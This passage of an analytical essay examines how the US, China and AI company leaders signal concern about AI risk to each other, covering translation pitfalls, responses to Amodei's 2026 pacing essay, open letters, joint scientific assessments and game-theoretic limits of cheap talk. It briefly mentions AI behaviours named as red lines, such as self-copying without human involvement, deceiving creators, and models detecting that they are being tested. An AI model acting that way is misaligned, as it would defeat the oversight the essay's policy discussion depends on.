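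Alerts require less agreement about the danger. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, China would want to know quickly whether it was under attack, and the United States would want China to believe that the break-in was an accident. Xiao warns that governments may have little time to tell a technical failure from a hostile act. Both countries would benefit from a quick explanation, even if one of them thought AI would never escape human control in any deeper sense. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while still aiming missiles at each other.

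This kind of support lasts only as long as each side's own reason for it. If China found a way to control political content without testing models before release, it might lose interest in the tests, and it would have no fear in common with the US as a reason to continue them. This risk matters little for alerts, which take little effort to maintain, and more for measures that delay products.

The two countries would find it much harder to support a joint slowdown if their reasons differed. Each would give up something it values for as long as the slowdown lasted, so each would need a reason strong enough to outweigh the loss. Labour unrest or deepfakes could justify slower deployment in China, but a government can restrict chatbots at home while its laboratories train more powerful models, and Beijing already does roughly that. Of the five dangers, only loss of control, and perhaps the fear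 of new weapons, gives a government a reason to slow the training itself. American officials worry less about loss of control than about a Chinese lead, and Chinese officials seem to expect loss of control to come later.

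## How concern is misread across countries and languages

American and Chinese leaders rarely hear each other's worries about AI directly. They mostly learn of them from translations, news reports and speeches written for other audiences, where the worries can be lost or distorted. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to real disagreements about values, undermine trust between cultures. They drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, and gave examples of errors on both sides.

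| Subject | Common belief | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Social credit in China | The state gives every citizen a single score | There are many separate schemes, and financial institutions give most of the scores |
| Privacy in China | The government hardly protects it | In November 2019, the public security ministry banned 100 apps for violating it |
| Privacy in the West | All Western countries resemble the United States | American and European laws and ideas differ considerably |
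| Chinese public spending on AI research | Figures widely reported in the United States | The figures may be wrong by a factor of ten |

These examples are older than today's AI, and most have little to do with catastrophe. The spending figures concern China's capability, so an American who learned the correct figures still wouldn't know whether Chinese leaders are worried. The examples show that misunderstandings exist, but not how much of the mistrust they cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements would remain, for instance about the relationship between the individual and the state.

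### Words without an exact match

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the names of both TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. An English translator has to choose between the two meanings, and either choice can mislead.

In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay that hostile forces could use AI against the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. If a translator had written "safety", Chen would have sounded like a researcher who fears losing control of AI. "Security" is more accurate, but it may lead an American to conclude that he cares only about keeping the Communist Party in power. The essay also warned of cyberattacks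 on critical infrastructure, which American officials fear too.

Chinese readers can miss distinctions in English for the same reason. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name signalled a change of priorities to English readers. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a Chinese reader might not notice that anything had changed.

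Arcesati pointed out that "control" can mean several things in Chinese statements. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the September summit, quotes Xi as telling Trump that humans must keep *guankong* over AI. The word combines "manage" and "control", and Chinese officials often use it for regulation, such as traffic control. The English phrase "human control of AI" loses the regulatory sense and suggests that people can stop a machine that resists them.

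Readers can misunderstand even a correct translation. Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) reported that AI ethics frameworks often fail outside the culture that produced them, because they rest on that culture's assumptions about harm and fairness. This suggests that a glossary of technical terms would solve only part of the problem, although the study did not measure how governments read each other.

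### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. He met Xi two days later and wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to CBS News, the White House went further and said both leaders had agreed to use it.

The Chinese foreign ministry answered on 26 September. *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the ministry respects the American "choice of the term". An AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, translates the phrase as "the US side's wording", and *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) gives "the U.S. formulation". The translations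 differ slightly, but China does not adopt the name in any of them. AFP adds that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation.

The ministry also said the parties could talk more and seek consensus, which implies they hadn't reached it. Anyone who read only the American version would think they had. The two governments therefore failed to establish common knowledge of even a simple fact about their own leaders' conversation.

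The difference in names did little harm, because both governments knew what they had arranged. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name for the new talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* cites Xinhua, which called them a bilateral AI dialogue.

The name would matter more in an agreement that set limits. When OpenAI's founders ask for shared limits on superintelligence, they mean AI far beyond human ability. Trump's "super intelligence" covers all AI, including a chatbot that looks up train times. The two English terms differ only by a space. Sputnik translates Trump's term as *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the usual Chinese term for AI far beyond human ability. A promise to limit *chaoji zhineng* could therefore apply to every AI company in the world,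 or perhaps to none for now if it means only AI far beyond human ability.

### Who speaks for a country

Readers can also understand a statement but be wrong about whose view it is. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi had called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". The phrase came from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. Sputnik reported that, eleven days after the editorial, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep discussing AI's risks and benefits instead of guarding against each other. A reader who took the editorial for Xi's view would not have expected him to say this.

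China's commerce ministry may have made a similar mistake. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But The Korea Times reports that the ministry made a similar complaint in reply to a joint advisory by the FBI and two other American agencies, which accused Chinese developers of maliciously distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). If the ministry was answering the advisory, it was right to blame the US government.

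*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, cites experts who think the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse share one aim, containing China. This resembles the error Jervis described, in which people see a rival's conduct as more centrally planned than it is. Amodei and Treasury Secretary Bessent do both want the United States to stay ahead. But the American debate was about whether to slow AI down, and Trump opposed Amodei on this so strongly that he called efforts to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy".

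Officials also say things to a home audience that they would not say to a foreign government, and foreigners hear them anyway. In an example from ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, the American deputy defence secretary Patrick Shanahan wrote to his department's employees that plenty of people talk about the threat from AI, but "we want to be the threat". He may only have wanted to motivate his staff, but a Chinese official could reasonably have read this as a statement of intent.

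Many statements of concern never reach the other country. The AI researcher Andrew Ng pointed out in 2017 that Chinese researchers usually speak English, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to Chinese work. That year, the Chinese company Tencent published a book with a detailed analysis of AI's ethics and governance, which got little coverage in English. Machine translation has since made such texts much easier to read, but someone still has to know they exist. Translation also doesn't guarantee a wide readership. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also published their paper in Chinese, but Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* notes that it received surprisingly little attention outside academic circles.

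The Global Times published its editorial on Amodei's essay within a day. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that same day about living alongside superhuman AI, and it went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a piece in an English-language newsletter, discussed the post five days later. The two cases are only loosely comparable, since a famous executive's essay would spread faster in any language.

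Liu expected AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he held back. He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. He cut one passage of the post short for fear of the censors. An Anthropic employee could learn from the post that someone at a Chinese rival also feels trapped in the race, but that he sees Anthropic as part of the danger.

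### Amodei's essay in Beijing

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Amodei's main American rivals soon backed him. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The Korea Times quotes him as writing that global pacing would require cooperation with China.

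But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of models.

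Chinese officials and newspapers responded within days. The Global Times editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, which saw three motives behind the American companies' joint position: blunting China's advance, winning favourable policies at home and keeping investors enthusiastic.

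An American lawmaker and a Chinese official could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same passages.

| What Amodei wrote | What an American lawmaker could infer | What a Chinese official could infer |
|---|---|---|
| A swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | The danger is close enough to justify a delay | The same, or that Anthropic is exaggerating to get rules that suit it |
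| A coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead | Slowing down doesn't mean losing to China | The slowdown would keep China in second place |
| The United States should not sell China powerful chips | American companies gain time to be careful | The United States wants to hold China back while asking for its help |
| Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | This is a hope, and the other steps can go ahead without it | China may join later, on terms that others have set |

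Chinese readers could also compare the essay with Anthropic's record. In September 2025, the company had barred customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. Three months later, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Anthropic considered chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that could let the Communist Party catch up. In a policy paper about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic insists that democracies must lead in AI.

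This record confirms that Amodei wants China to stay behind, but also suggests that he didn't invent his safety concern in September to justify this. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he explained how he thought the two aims fitted together. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises his plan in Spanish as keeping a two-year lead through export controls and using part of that time to build in safeguards. He argued that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. An American lawmaker might find this reassuring, but a Chinese official would notice that the plan works only while China is behind.

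### A misreading or a mixed message

Poor translation and cultural distance are probably not the only reasons for the Chinese response, because some American readers reacted the same way. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, also accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds it contradictory to warn that AI may escape human control while seeking safety in an American lead, because the United States might not control such an AI either.

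The Chinese critics had noticed the offer to cooperate. According to Stan, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang acknowledged that Amodei thought a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but complained that Amodei also wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead.

The critics were right that Amodei wanted to contain China. Their claim that he wanted to exclude it from AI governance was weaker, because the third step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. China Daily's complaint was fairer: it compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before deciding whom to invite.

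They also had little evidence that the safety concern was a pretence. The passages about chips do not favour either explanation, because an executive would have written them whether they feared both AI and China or only Chinese competition. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would actually slow down. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had delayed training counts against his prediction, if the delay was real.

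A Chinese official also had good reason to take the hostile half of the essay more seriously than the cooperative half. American limits on chip sales were already in force, while the slowdown was a private citizen's proposal that the president rejected within two days.

Even if the Chinese government had believed everything Amodei wrote about safety, it could still have turned him down. In the earlier game, a moderately concerned China would hold back only if it saw at least a 1/2 chance that the United States would too. But if a joint slowdown would fix China in second place, it might be worth only 3.2 to China instead of 4, and China would then need to see at least a 5/6 chance. If a joint slowdown were worth less than 3, the payoff from racing while the United States holds back, China would race even if it were certain of American restraint.

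Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, likewise argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He wants the United States to secure a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Such a threat can work only if the United States would not carry it out once China agreed, whereas Amodei presented the chip restrictions as something to maintain. The Korea Times quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

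The September dispute thus only partly supports the idea that misunderstanding is the main problem. A better understanding of Amodei might have convinced more Chinese readers that he was sincere, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who should lead.

Amodei's essay could have put less emphasis on China as a threat. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests stressing what both sides stand to lose. He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. But if Amodei had left out the chip restrictions, he might have lost the American readers who would accept a slowdown only if their country stayed ahead. Because he published the essay, Chinese readers could also see what he said to reassure Americans. Writing to Beijing privately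 would have avoided this, but it would not have made his concern common knowledge.

Some of the concern in the Chinese replies also failed to reach readers in the West. The Global Times editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", and China Daily called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. Both suggest that Chinese commentators shared some of Amodei's worry, but the headlines in NDTV and Stan's report were about the Cold War.

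### The same charge against China

Trump's remark about a conspiracy comes close to the opposite charge, that talk of safety helps China by slowing America down. He was attacking people who wanted his own administration to step in, and said they could let China overtake the United States. The same charge against Beijing would be that Chinese leaders warn about AI to slow Americans down while Chinese companies catch up.

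There is some evidence for this. China is behind, so it would benefit from an American pause that it didn't have to join. Warning about the dangers also requires little of China and, as Xiaomeng Lu noted, suits a country that wants to lead global AI governance. Some Chinese models have had poor safeguards. Amodei said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model did worse than any other model Anthropic had tested and had no blocks at all against producing dangerous information. But he runs a competing company, and that test is now old.

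The strongest evidence against the charge is the Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay. The foreign ministry criticised it, and state newspapers attacked it. If Chinese leaders had mainly wanted America to slow down, they could have welcomed a plan for a slowdown that several leading American companies supported.

The strength of this evidence depends on how a scheming government would have behaved. Such a government might also have attacked the essay, because the chip restrictions would hurt China and Chinese praise could have discredited the slowdown in Washington. Suppose an American official initially thought a ploy and sincere concern were equally likely. If a scheming government had a 40 percent chance of attacking the essay and a sincere one had an 80 percent chance, the attack should lower the official's probability of a ploy from 1/2 to 1/3.

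Other Chinese statements fit both explanations. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that Washington's focus on containing China could push safety and long-term risks aside. Someone might say this to slow America down or because they were worried about AI.

In the same February 2025 interview, Amodei said that the Chinese side had not shown much interest in American safety proposals. That lack of interest was discouraging for cooperation, but it is hard to reconcile with a Chinese plan to trap the United States in safety agreements. Chinese officials also discuss AI's dangers at home, in rules and standards that apply to Chinese companies and do nothing to slow America. But those rules mostly cover forbidden content, so they are better evidence that the government fears unrest than that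 it fears runaway AI.

A government can also be sincerely worried about AI and still hope that its rival slows down first. Amodei seems to have both motives, since he fears AI and wants China to stay behind. So an American official who concluded that Chinese leaders were sincere would still need to find out whether they would accept limits on how powerful a model their own companies may train.

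## Making concern public: letters, declarations and joint assessments

Publishing a concern doesn't by itself make it common knowledge. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe examined why societies spend so much on ceremonies, rallies and festivals that tell people little new. He argued that people at a ceremony also learn what the others there have seen and heard. One of his examples is the advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh computer during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with existing machines, so it was a better buy if many other people bought one. Super Bowl viewers knew that millions of others were watching, and that those others knew it too. A leaflet mailed to each viewer would have told them just as much about the computer, but not that the others had received one.

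Whether a statement creates common knowledge depends on who sees it, whether they can tell that the others see it too, and whether it is clear enough for each to know how the others will understand it. A public reply helps because it shows that somebody has read the original.

### Who signed which words

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some Chinese professors also signed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. That November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both joined. Companies attended the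 summit but were not parties to the declaration. After each statement, it was common knowledge among the signers that all of them were willing to acknowledge a risk of catastrophe in public. But a company or government that intended to race could have signed too, since neither text required anyone to slow down.

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on more specific wording at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in England in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. In the Venice recommendations, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the group called for an international body to make sure that states register advanced models and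 set tripwires for dangerous ones. It also wanted developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines agreed in Beijing, such as copying themselves without human involvement or deceiving their creators.

The participants met in person and agreed on one text, so they had common knowledge of what they had accepted. Because the red lines name particular behaviours, Chinese and Western participants could also be fairly sure that they meant the same thing by losing control. It is less clear that Xi and Trump mean the same thing when they talk about it. But the people who run the leading companies and the two governments were not there. Gardels observes that the scientists who first developed AI fear it most, while the most ambitious and least cautious people now drive its development.

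He compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957, and he credits those conferences with helping to achieve several arms control treaties. However, he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and he gives no evidence of how much the scientists contributed to the treaties. The dialogues would reassure governments only if American officials believed that the Chinese government listens to Yao, and Chinese officials believed that the US government listens to scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

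In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The mix of signatories made it hard to see the concern as the view of one political party, and readers could expect other readers to notice this too. They could see just as easily that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed.

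Until then, the people who would have to hold back had signed only statements that didn't ask them to. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* went a little further, because people who build the most capable models signed it. An early copy lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and the letter had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The best-known signatories were listed with their employers, so a researcher at OpenAI could see that senior people at Anthropic and Meta had signed the same words, and that those people could see OpenAI's names too. Amodei was the only head of a leading company among the first twenty names, and none of the twenty worked for xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese company.

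The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That description is accurate, but the letter did not establish that any signatory, let alone any signatory's employer, wanted to slow down immediately.

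The personal comments beneath the letter show how much its signatories could still disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down the race. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, endorsed the general aim but warned that executing it badly could make things worse. Readers could be sure only that all the signatories wanted a slowdown to become possible.

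### Assessments that rivals write together

A joint scientific assessment can change what all parties think at once, whereas an open letter reveals what people already think. If a report convinces company A that the danger is greater than it believed, A's payoff from racing while B holds back (x) falls. If A knows that B has read the same report, A also has some reason to think that B's x has fallen. Neither company has to reveal anything about its motives.

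The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the broadest such assessment. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, which more than 100 experts worked on, in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, backed the second edition, but TIME reported that the United States declined. The experts review the evidence on each risk and note where they disagree, but don't recommend policies. Governments that backed the report can expect one another to know this evidence. But Chinese officials can't infer from the report that the United States accepts the evidence, and no government is obliged to act on it.

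The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets priorities for AI safety research, included more of the competing companies. It came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for organisations in China. The list of contributors also includes people from British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but nobody listed is from xAI, DeepSeek or a US government body.

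The contributors want tests for loss of control that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, clear red lines for the ability to undermine human control, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. These requests show that their shared concern goes beyond political control or forbidden content. The contributors now have common knowledge that specialists at rival companies in both countries consider these problems urgent.

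Bengio and colleagues stress that the consensus is about science, not policy. They argue that sharing much of this research benefits every party, with little or no loss of competitive advantage. This probably explains why so many competitors could take part, but it also means that their participation is weak evidence of who would accept a slowdown. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to use them. If they are right, companies could share a complete understanding of the danger and still neglect safety.

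### The company leaders in September and November

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI had reached "a time that calls for extreme caution". Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that he also expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Amodei therefore had reason to hope that OpenAI would respond favourably when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later.

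Berkowitz's timeline for 12 September begins with Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m., Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details still needed work.

This exchange did more to create common knowledge among the companies than any of the letters. Those who spoke led or represented companies that would have to hold back, and each reply showed that its author had read the essay. By evening, it was common knowledge among the four men that all of them had endorsed pacing. Berkowitz's account does not mention the heads of Meta and Microsoft, and he notes that nothing similar was happening in China.

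It was less clear exactly what they had endorsed. Amodei had written that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they were safe, not halting training. Musk's three words don't show whether he agreed with all of this or only with the warning. The clearest overlap was between Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to admit them. He also said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules before working on safety. David Sacks dared both companies to show they meant it by slowing down without waiting for the government.

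Over the next eleven weeks, Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI paused some of its training. But new models kept appearing, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon (thezvi, *AI #196*). In the same period, Anthropic went public in the largest such offering in history, while Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a safety law more likely. The leaders still distrusted one another after the September agreement. On 26 November, Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei had accused rival chief executives of trading in slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

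Four days later, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published more detailed proposals within hours of each other. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out Amodei's principles for legislation.

| Question | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What should have a limit? | How fast AI can improve itself | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| What must a company do first? | Meet safety standards suited to the model's capability, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Show that it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold |
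| Who enforces this? | Public authorities, who could block training, internal use or release | They don't specify |

Both proposals would make further progress depend on safeguards, which is more specific than anything the two companies had agreed on in September. The Business Times reports that both companies also supported three bills to tighten American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The agreement did not extend to China, and Lifland objects that Amodei's second essay hardly mentions international coordination. The global pact that Hassabis backed differed from both companies' proposals.

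OpenAI's proposal is too vague for a rival to know what it would have to do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what the consequence would be for breaking the rules. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

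In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. Someone could hold both positions, but the later promise would then be hard to keep if other developers carried on, and Altman and Brockman didn't explain how to stop those developers.

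A joint statement from early December shows that the same companies can name a specific problem and remedy. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. But a company that improves its encryption protects itself even if its rivals do nothing, so its trust threshold is close to zero.

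### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that even a perfectly clear promise may contain no information. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player therefore does better by cooperating only if they are more than 7/8 sure that the other will too.

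Suppose they talk beforehand and Alice promises to cooperate. She wants Bob to believe her whether or not she means it. If she cooperates, his cooperation gets her 9 instead of 0, and if she doesn't, it gets her 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Bob learns nothing from it about what she will do.

The game between companies A and B has the same problem unless concern is strong.

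| A's concern and plan | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races | What A gains by persuading B to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any concern, plans to hold back | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Weak, plans to race | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Moderate, plans to race | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong, plans to race | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A weakly concerned company gains as much from being believed as one that intends to keep its word. At moderate concern, a company that plans to race because it doesn't trust B still gains 2. Only a strongly concerned company has no reason to make a false promise, but B usually doesn't know how concerned A is. The objection is therefore strongest where doubt about motives is the main obstacle, as it may be among AI companies. The objection applies to expressions of worry as well as promises, since either may persuade B to hold back.

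The objection leaves open whether B should trust the promise. If B believes A and holds back, a moderately concerned A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so A would want to keep its promise if it expected B to trust it. Aumann argues that B has no proof of this, and that A may still race because it fears that B distrusts it.

### What talk does in experiments

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested whether communication helps people coordinate. Participants chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 points if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, both partners chose the safe option in almost every pair. When one partner could first announce an intention, 53 percent of pairs both chose the risky option in the later rounds. When both could announce one, 91 percent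 did. A participant who had heard nothing back might still doubt that the partner would follow, and two-way messages removed much of that doubt. This is one reason to think that the replies to Amodei on 12 September mattered more than his essay alone would have.

However, the safe option paid 800 whatever the partner did. Like a company with strong concern, a participant who planned to play safe gained nothing by misleading the partner, so Aumann's objection did not apply.

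Gary Charness tested the objection in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). In his game, a participant who played safe earned more if the partner took the risk, so participants had a reason to lie. One partner sent a message about what he or she would do. Most pairs still reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but messages worked less well when the sender chose first. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) compared games with and without such a reason to lie and found that agreements were more fragile when players had one.

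People are therefore more trusting, and more trustworthy, than Aumann's argument suggests, but the incentive to lie still makes talk less effective. Charness's result about timing is especially relevant to AI companies. A chief executive who calls for restraint before deciding on the next training run may feel bound by that call or expect rivals to act on it. If the run has already started in secret, the same call can only influence the rivals. Outsiders rarely know which situation a company is in.

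As in the experiments on common knowledge, the participants had little to lose and knew each other's payoffs exactly. None of them could be a committed racer, who always gains by lying, so the high rates of cooperation show only what talk can achieve when both sides are known to prefer the better outcome.

### How publicity can backfire

A public invitation to sign something can reveal how few people agree. Suppose six companies are considering restraint, and each can tolerate one racer among its five rivals. Company A is moderately concerned, so it holds back if it sees at least an even chance that no more than one rival will race. If it gives each rival an 80 percent chance of holding back and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that no more than one will race is 74 percent, so A holds back. Someone then asks all six to sign a public pledge, and two refuse. If A raises its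 estimate to 85 percent for each of the other three signers and lowers it to 40 percent for each company that refused, that chance falls to 45 percent, so A races. The other signers can make the same calculation and expect one another to make it.

Yet the two companies may have refused only because their lawyers disliked the wording. Something similar happened at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that China and dozens of other countries supported. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so its objection was partly that the text was too weak. But the most visible result was that two leading countries from the Bletchley summit no longer signed what the others did.

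Open letters carry the same risk. The July letter impressed observers who had expected fewer signatures, but the companies employ thousands of people who did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. A senator who had assumed nearly everyone at these companies was worried could reasonably have lowered that estimate after counting the names.

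Public statements also give observers a standard for judging later conduct. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If Amodei had never called for a slower pace, rivals would have learned only that Anthropic was moving quickly. After his essay, they could also take the finding as evidence that the company was not acting on his call. This evidence is useful if the call was insincere. But if Anthropic was sincere and needed more time to change course, the report could make rivals trust it less than if Amodei had said nothing.

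When everyone knows which concern is welcome, people may also express it to please their audience. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so the other companies overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That overestimate is the opposite of the mistake the third premise describes, and better publicity would not correct it.

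Finally, publicity can remove vagueness that helps people cooperate. In September, four leaders with different plans could all support "pacing". Once two companies had explained what they wanted, readers could see that one was relying on federal law and the other on standards shared by developers. The added clarity was probably worth it, because a slowdown that each company defined for itself would soon lead to accusations of cheating. But the leaders might never have agreed in public if they'd had to settle these questions at the start.

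Governments have stronger reasons for discretion. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy promised Khrushchev that the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey, on condition that the promise stayed secret. The two leaders had common knowledge of the promise, but American voters and most NATO allies did not know about it. Kennedy would have found a public trade much harder to defend. An American official who privately accepts that AI needs rules may likewise have to deny it if a foreign government or a chief executive makes the point in public.

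Organisers can reduce these risks by choosing their audience. They can collect signatures in confidence and publish them only if enough people sign, so that a failed letter reveals nothing. The heads of the six companies could also meet in private, which would give them common knowledge of one another's positions without revealing those positions to voters or shareholders. But Chinese companies and both governments would not share that knowledge, and competitors who meet in secret to agree on a slower pace may have to defend themselves in an antitrust court.

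## Showing concern at a cost: pauses, conditional promises and verification

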